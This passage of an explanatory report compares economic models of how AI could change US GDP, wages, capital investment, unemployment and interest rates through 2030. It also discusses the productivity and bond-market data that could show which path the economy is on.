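Automation makes capital grow faster than GDP, because the tasks that people give up now need machines. If AI only helped workers, capital would grow roughly in step with GDP.

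The investment this requires is hard to believe on the extreme path. Capital in the model starts at about 3.5 times annual GDP, so a 56 percent increase is worth almost two years of GDP. Nearly all of it has to be added between mid-2026 and 2030, which would take about 56 percent of GDP a year on top of normal investment. The substantial path requires about 14 percent of GDP a year. For comparison, US investment in AI hardware in 2026 is about 2 percent of GDP above its 2022 level.

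Foreign savers could pay for some of this investment, but someone would still have to build the equipment. Even when Korinek and colleagues assume that capital responds much less to higher returns, the extreme path requires extra investment of about a third of GDP a year.

### Who gains and who loses

Total pay on the extreme path is almost the same as it would be without AI, because workers receive 45 percent of a much larger GDP instead of 60 percent of a smaller one. Owners of capital receive nearly all the extra GDP, and their income rises by 81 percent. Cognitive workers as a group earn 31 percent less, while other workers gain about as much as cognitive workers lose. A transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' income.

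The unemployment forecast depends on how easily people can change occupation. In normal times, about one in seven people who find a job moves into or out of the cognitive group. The extreme path assumes that a displaced office worker's search for other kinds of work is less than a quarter as effective as usual. No direct evidence supports this figure, because AI has not yet displaced many people.

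The result also depends on how quickly pay adjusts. When demand for cognitive work falls, firms can cut wages or jobs, and the model needs an assumption about which they will cut. The table shows the extreme path under three assumptions.

| Speed at which cognitive wages adjust | Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | Unemployment, cognitive workers | GDP, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | −42.2% | 2.6% | +36.6% |
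| Half the gap in one year (default) | −11.5% | 17.9% | +32.4% |
| Half the gap in seven years | +2.8% | 24.0% | +29.2% |

Estimates of how readily real workers' pay falls vary widely. Employers rarely cut the pay of people who keep their jobs, but displaced workers often accept 10 to 20 percent less in a new job. The model's prediction that cognitive workers would suffer under the extreme path is therefore more reliable than its predicted unemployment rate of 17.9 percent.

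Workers could also do badly with less powerful AI. Korinek and colleagues combine the capability, diffusion and gains of the substantial path with the disruption of the extreme one, and assume capital is slow to respond. GDP rises by 7.2 percent, but total pay falls by the equivalent of 4.3 percent of GDP. Compensating cognitive workers would use up 84 percent of the gain, compared with about a third on the extreme path.

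### What the public's expectations imply

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, how often people would use it, how much time it saves, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. Twenty-four percent thought AI could already build and maintain a working software product. Fifty-two percent expected it to be able to run a small online business without employees by 2030, and 39 percent expected it to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by then. Another 40 percent thought it would never be able to.

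The survey did not ask about GDP, so the researchers converted each person's answers into model inputs and calculated the GDP gain. The median gain in 2030 is 8.6 percent, close to the gain under the substantial path, and the middle half of respondents range from 3 to 19 percent. These results cover only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions. The survey asked many of the others about 2027 instead of 2030, and some chose "not sure".

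The match with the substantial path depends on how the researchers converted the answers. They treat the eight tasks as a scale for almost all cognitive work, so someone who expects AI to do six of them counts as expecting it to affect 71 percent of such work. But when the survey asked people in cognitive jobs about their own hours, the median answer was 27 percent. Using that figure would lower the affected share of all work from 44 to 17 percent and cut the productivity gain by more than half. However, the question about time savings concerned today's AI, so its answers may understate the gains people expect by 2030.

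When Karger and colleagues asked the public about growth directly, the median forecast was 2.4 percent a year for 2025–29. The median result here implies faster growth, about 3.4 percent a year from 2024 to 2030. People may expect obstacles that the model leaves out, or they may not have thought through what their views on AI imply for the economy. The two surveys cannot show which explanation is right.

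### What the model takes as given

The pace of AI progress is an input, so the model provides no evidence about whether the extreme path is likely or even possible. The model also doesn't cover every serious forecast. On the extreme path, AI does about half of today's cognitive work in 2030, whereas the AI Futures Project's forecasters see a 35 to 65 percent chance that it will be *able* to do all white-collar work before 2028. If AI could affect all cognitive work but diffusion and the gain per task stayed the same, the productivity gain would be only about a quarter larger. To represent a much faster transition, the model would also need faster diffusion or larger gains per task.

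The model is built so that research has almost no effect. The share of GDP spent on research in any given year does not depend on AI. On the extreme path, GDP is a third larger by 2030, so research spending is too, but the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger. It would eventually be about 10 percent larger, but that would take decades. New ideas also do not improve AI in the model. The modellers chose 0.80 as the value the gain per task reaches, and they describe the benefits of AI improving itself as "hard-coded" into that number.

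Davidson and colleagues' model, which Korinek also worked on, can produce explosive growth because it includes the feedback from research to better AI. The small research effect in the Anthropic Institute's model is therefore not evidence against an intelligence explosion.

The model also excludes advances in robotics, which is one reason Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. Pay outside cognitive work rises by 34 percent on the extreme path because AI does not automate those jobs while the rest of the economy grows. If robots could do the work of builders and drivers, displaced office workers would have fewer jobs to move into, and the average wage might fall, as it does in Korinek and Suh's model.

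### Attaching probabilities to the paths

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their paths, so their results do not give an expected outcome. Readers can add their own. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the modest path has a 60 percent chance, the substantial path 30 percent and the extreme path 10 percent. The average GDP gain in 2030 is then

0.6 × 1.6 + 0.3 × 8.3 + 0.1 × 32.4 = 6.7 percent

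Almost half of the 6.69 percent average (3.24 points) comes from the least likely path. Moving 5 points of probability from the modest path to the extreme one would raise the average to 8.2 percent. Small disagreements about an unlikely outcome can therefore change an expected value more than large disagreements about likely ones.

Averaging the inputs first and running the model once would understate the productivity gain. With the same weights, the average share of tasks affected is 26 percent, average diffusion is 30 percent and the average gain per task is 0.395. Their product is about a third smaller than the average productivity gain across the three paths, because averaging each input separately misses how high capability, wide use and large gains reinforce each other when they occur together.

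The scenario probabilities from Karger and colleagues' survey would not be suitable weights for these paths either, because each path also fixes how much firms use AI and how much they gain from it.

An average can also be a poor guide to policy. With the illustrative weights, average unemployment in 2030 is 4.9 percent, a rate that occurs on none of the paths. An unemployment insurance fund built for 4.9 percent would be larger than necessary on two of the paths and far too small if unemployment reached 11.9 percent. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek recommends using scenarios to test how existing institutions would cope with each future, and looking for policies that work reasonably well in all of them. An insurance fund that automatically received more money when unemployment rose would meet this standard, even if people disagreed about the probabilities.

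## Data that could tell the paths apart

US data so far show only small effects of AI on jobs and productivity. Korinek and colleagues point out that the effects could stay small, or the country could be at the very beginning of a much larger change. Their modest and extreme paths end far apart in 2030, but almost all of the divergence comes after 2027.

### Why the early years look alike

A simple calculation with the S-shaped adoption curve shows that data from the early years do little to distinguish a gradual path from a fast one. Suppose people use AI for 2 percent of all work today. On the gradual path, AI will never be useful for more than 6 percent of work, and the adoption speed k is 0.8. On the fast path, AI will eventually be useful for all work, and k is 0.6.

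| Share of work done with AI | Two years ago | One year ago | Today | In one year | In two years | In four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual path | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% |
| Fast path | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 3.6% | 6.3% | 18.4% |

The two paths have the same history to one decimal place, but the share on the fast path is more than three times as high as on the other in four years and about fifteen times as high in ten. The early part of an S-curve shows how fast use is growing but almost nothing about the ceiling.

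Economic statistics are even less useful for telling the paths apart. If workers receive 60 percent of income and the gain per task is 0.45, as on Korinek and colleagues' substantial path, next year's gap of 0.4 points would change output by 0.1 percent. A single revision in December 2026 changed the estimated level of US output per hour by three times as much. After four years, the gap would change output by about 3.5 percent, which would be easy to see in the statistics.

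### Productivity growth

Acemoglu forecasts that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage point a year to productivity growth, too little to detect in national statistics. Goldman Sachs expects 1.5 points a year once AI is widely adopted, and models of explosive growth predict that the increase will eventually be far larger.

The latest US figures are high but noisy. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports the first estimate of growth in output per hour, an annual rate of 3.6 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised this to 4.9 percent, the highest since 2020. Growth over the whole year was 2.4 percent, revised up from 2.1 percent. Since late 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year, much faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the average since 1947.

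Economists disagree about what caused the pickup. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, argues in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom*, which the Chinese news site Huxiu summarised in July 2026, that AI had nothing to do with it. In Luck's account, firms held on to more workers than they needed during the pandemic, and productivity rose as they later reversed this. Luck offers three pieces of evidence:

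- Slower growth in labour input accounts for the whole pickup, while growth in capital slowed. Large-scale use of AI should have come with more capital.
- The San Francisco Fed estimates TFP growth after correcting for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. It was only 0.07 percent in the four quarters to early 2026, when output per hour grew by 2.5 percent.
- Across industries, labour hoarding in the pandemic helps explain productivity gains, but none of six measures of AI use does.

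Federal Reserve research also plays down AI's role, for somewhat different reasons. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports that more investment and heavier use of equipment and labour explain much of the improvement. This is hard to reconcile with Luck's finding that capital grew more slowly. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, conclude that the pickup probably reflects causes that predate generative AI.

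Jason Furman, who once chaired the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, told the Chinese news outlet Yicai in July 2026 that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. In the same article, Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD calculated that TFP had fallen in 2026 and saw no AI miracle. His calculation predates the strong third quarter, but one quarter is not enough to overturn it.

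Furman's estimate of half a point over more than six years is less than 0.1 point a year, which is closer to the sceptics' estimates than it sounds. But that half point is already between a third and a half of the GDP gain Acemoglu forecasts for a whole decade. If Furman is right, Acemoglu's forecast will probably be too low, even without a boom.

Productivity data can also understate AI's eventual effect. Furman thinks some firms are on the downward part of the J-curve because they have hired people to work out how to use AI, and that perhaps 10 percent of firms have already achieved big gains. Data by industry help a little. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that growth in output per hour in that sector has sped up sharply during the generative AI years and far outpaced national growth. AI's effects should appear in this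 sector first, but technology companies also overhired during the pandemic, so later job cuts could produce the same pattern.

### The labour share

Korinek and colleagues' paths have workers' share of income falling by 0.6, 3.9 or 14.8 percentage points by 2030. The share barely changes in Jones and Tonetti's baseline, but full automation would push it towards zero.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest estimate of workers' share of output in the nonfarm business sector is 52.7 percent, for the third quarter of 2026. That is the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the year, output per hour rose 2.4 percent but real hourly pay rose only 0.7 percent.

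However, the labour share was already declining long before generative AI, so a record low is much less surprising than it sounds. Changes in profits also move it from quarter to quarter. Profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7 percent over the year, and the labour share cannot show whether that came from automation, higher prices or a temporary boom. A continued fall of about one percentage point a year would be more informative, especially if the fall were largest in the industries that use AI most.

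### Jobs and wages in exposed occupations

On Korinek and colleagues' substantial path, employment in cognitive occupations falls by 4 percent by 2030, while wages there barely change.

Carollo and colleagues find that AI has had small and somewhat mixed effects on the labour market so far. Furman sees signs of disruption among young workers and in particular industries, but not more widely. Korinek and colleagues report that studies of starting wages in occupations exposed to AI have conflicting results.

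An AI Frontiers commentary proposes using wages to decide between Acemoglu and Korinek. According to the commentary, a fall in copywriters' wages while nurses, teachers and tradespeople remain valuable would support Acemoglu, and shrinking wage gaps across occupations would support Korinek. The test is unreliable because Korinek's extreme path also has pay falling for office workers and rising for tradespeople. A better test is how many kinds of cognitive work lose value. Losses confined to copywriting and customer service would fit Acemoglu's short list of easy tasks, but losses that spread to law, management and engineering would not.

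Employment figures can overstate or understate the job losses caused by AI. Mihov thinks some companies blame AI for layoffs that actually correct earlier over-hiring, while building data centres creates jobs that can hide losses elsewhere. Firms might also reduce hiring or pay before they dismiss anyone, so young workers' job prospects are likely to change before total employment does.

### AI companies' revenue

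Revenue measures what customers will pay for AI, so it is harder to exaggerate than a survey answer. If firms soon run out of profitable uses, as Arnon expects, revenue growth should level off within a few years. Forecasters who expect a fast transition think revenue will keep multiplying. Carollo and colleagues report that AI model developers have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's gross output. Gross output includes what companies buy from others, such as rented computing power, so it overstates these developers' contribution to GDP.

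Revenue also depends heavily on price. Americans earn roughly $19 trillion a year from work. If AI companies charged a tenth of what people would earn for the same work, AI would bring in about $75 billion a year in the United States on the modest path, where it does 4 percent of all work, and about $560 billion on the extreme path, where it does 30 percent. But if competition lowered the price to a hundredth of human pay, revenue on the extreme path would be only $56 billion. Low revenue could therefore mean that AI is of little use or very cheap. High revenue could include trials that customers later abandon.

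### AI's share of AI research

If AI research is close to an intelligence explosion, AI's share of the research work should approach 100 percent, and progress should keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. If weak links dominate, AI's share can still rise a lot, but the tasks left to people limit the speed of progress. Acemoglu's forecast leaves out AI research, so it includes no prediction about either measure.

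At Anthropic, AI's share had reached 26 percent by August 2026, and METR estimates that progress there has roughly doubled in speed. Tadepalli warns that there is no agreed measure. Each company publishes different statistics, and nobody knows whether these are the important ones.

The tasks left to people limit research just as they limit output, so the share of tasks AI does is not a measure of how fast research goes. With σ at 0.61, as in Tadepalli's model, even unlimited computing power for running AI would increase research at most 2.2-fold if AI did 26 percent of the tasks, 5.9-fold if it did 50 percent and about 370-fold if it did 90 percent. METR's estimate of a doubling is close to the 2.2-fold limit, which would be surprising if AI did exactly 26 percent of the work and nothing else. But AI also helps people with the rest, and its share may have risen between August and METR's assessment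 in October.

The most useful unknown to measure is how quickly AI becomes more efficient at a fixed set of tasks. According to Tadepalli, knowing this rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about a software explosion, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did.

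A speedup in AI research would still have to spread to other fields. AI Frontiers suggests watching patents per dollar of research, the time from the start of a project to its first patent, and success rates in clinical trials. In May 2026 it found no clear change in patents per researcher or drug approval times. These measures lag by years, so they can miss recent advances, especially in mathematics, where results need neither laboratories nor patents.

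### What interest rates reveal

Investors also make forecasts, and they put money behind them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that an expected growth explosion should raise long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save and more reason to borrow. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save either. In the simplest case:

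real interest rate = ρ + γ × growth of consumption

Here ρ (rho) is people's impatience plus the yearly risk of extinction, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, consumption growth of 1 percent a year gives an interest rate of 2 percent, while growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

Historical data offer some support. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds have tended to come before faster growth, though the observations overlap and so provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would. In their original post, Chow and colleagues concluded from low 30- to 50-year rates that either transformative AI is far off or markets are badly wrong. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March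 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not appeared in interest rates.

Low rates are good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth, but investors may still see a small chance of it. Suppose they see a 10 percent chance that 30 percent growth is about to begin and otherwise expect 1 percent. With the same settings, the ten-year rate would be 3.0 percent and the thirty-year rate 2.4 percent, compared with 2 percent for both if investors saw no chance of a boom. At even odds, the ten-year rate would be 8.4 percent. A small chance of a boom raises rates only slightly because an extra dollar is worth very little in a boom, so bond prices depend mostly on the futures without one.

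The link also weakens if growth brings new goods that keep extra money valuable, or if people care mainly about their income relative to others'. The discussion in *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* concludes that new goods have historically slowed the decline in the value of extra consumption without stopping it. Low rates would then still be evidence, but weaker evidence.

### How bonds respond to new AI models

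In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) test whether news about AI changes interest rates. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Contrary to the simple prediction, US government bond yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

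The fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. Around the other 13, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison uses randomly chosen dates in the same years. Chance would produce results as strong as those for the 17 releases less than 1 percent of the time within 15 trading days of a release, and 4 percent of the time with a 30-day window.

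In the simplest model, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth or a lower risk of an extreme outcome such as extinction. Andrews and Farboodi favoured this reading in their first version, *Pricing Transformative AI*. The newer estimate is that an average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points, most of the economy's normal growth. It is hard to believe that AI progress made investors so pessimistic, and the latest version gives more weight to other explanations.

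On one path, the gains go to few people. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero because investors who fear being left out of the boom want safe assets. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) reports evidence that fits this account. Yields fell around releases of closed models, whose owners keep control of them, but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download and run.

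Against this explanation, Andrews and Farboodi find little unusual movement in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares, which should rise if good AI news enriches shareholders. One possible answer, from *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), is that ordinary investors cannot buy shares in every AI company. Much of the expected gain could therefore go to private owners without moving the stock market. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, since an earlier model in Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) found that a race to own wealth before AI arrives would push interest rates up.

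Another explanation is that growth makes government debt safer. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* uses official budget estimates in which, if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower, the US government would lose $572 billion in revenue over a decade but spend only $43 billion less on mandatory programs. Faster growth would instead improve the budget. But if investors had become less worried about US debt, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen, and Andrews and Farboodi find no strong pattern in that price.

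Heavy borrowing by AI companies to build data centres pushes real interest rates up, because it competes for savings whether or not the investment later pays off. A rise in real rates could therefore reflect the building boom rather than a belief in explosive growth. The bond studies are good evidence that investors take AI seriously, but they don't show what investors expect it to do.

### Readings that would count against each model

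Korinek and colleagues' extreme path will be the easiest to check. It has GDP growing 15 percent in 2029 and reaching 32 percent above its no-AI level by the start of 2030, which implies that GDP is already about 17 percent above that level at the start of 2029. If growth in 2028 were below 5 percent, GDP would have to be more than 13 percent above its no-AI level when that year began. That would conflict with the extreme path, in which almost all of the divergence comes after 2027.

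The other thresholds in the table are rougher. For example, three years of 3 percent productivity growth would raise output about 2.4 percent above its long-run trend, more than Acemoglu's highest GDP estimate for the whole decade. The table omits *GATE*'s default run because investment and growth have already fallen far short of its projections.

| Model or forecast | Reading that would count against it | By about |
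|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh, full automation in 5 years | real wages are still rising | end of 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | leading AI companies still need people for most of their research | end of 2028 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme path | US growth in 2028 is below 5% | early 2029 |
| Acemoglu | productivity grows by more than 3% a year for three years, and TFP corrected for intensity of use rises strongly too | end of 2029 |
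| Jones and Tonetti, AI continues the past | US growth exceeds 5% for three years in a row | early 2030s |
| Goldman Sachs | most firms use AI, but productivity growth still averages less than 2% | 2033 |
| Jones and Tonetti, whole economy improves like computers | US growth is still about 2% | 2035 |
| Davidson and colleagues | AI does all software research and 5% of other work, but AI progress does not accelerate | two years after AI reaches that point |
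| Chow and colleagues' interest-rate test | growth explodes without an earlier rise in long-term real rates | whenever growth explodes |

A recession could produce several of the low readings, and a recovery from one could produce the high ones. The evidence would be much stronger if growth were fastest in the industries that rely most on AI and if total factor productivity rose along with output per hour.
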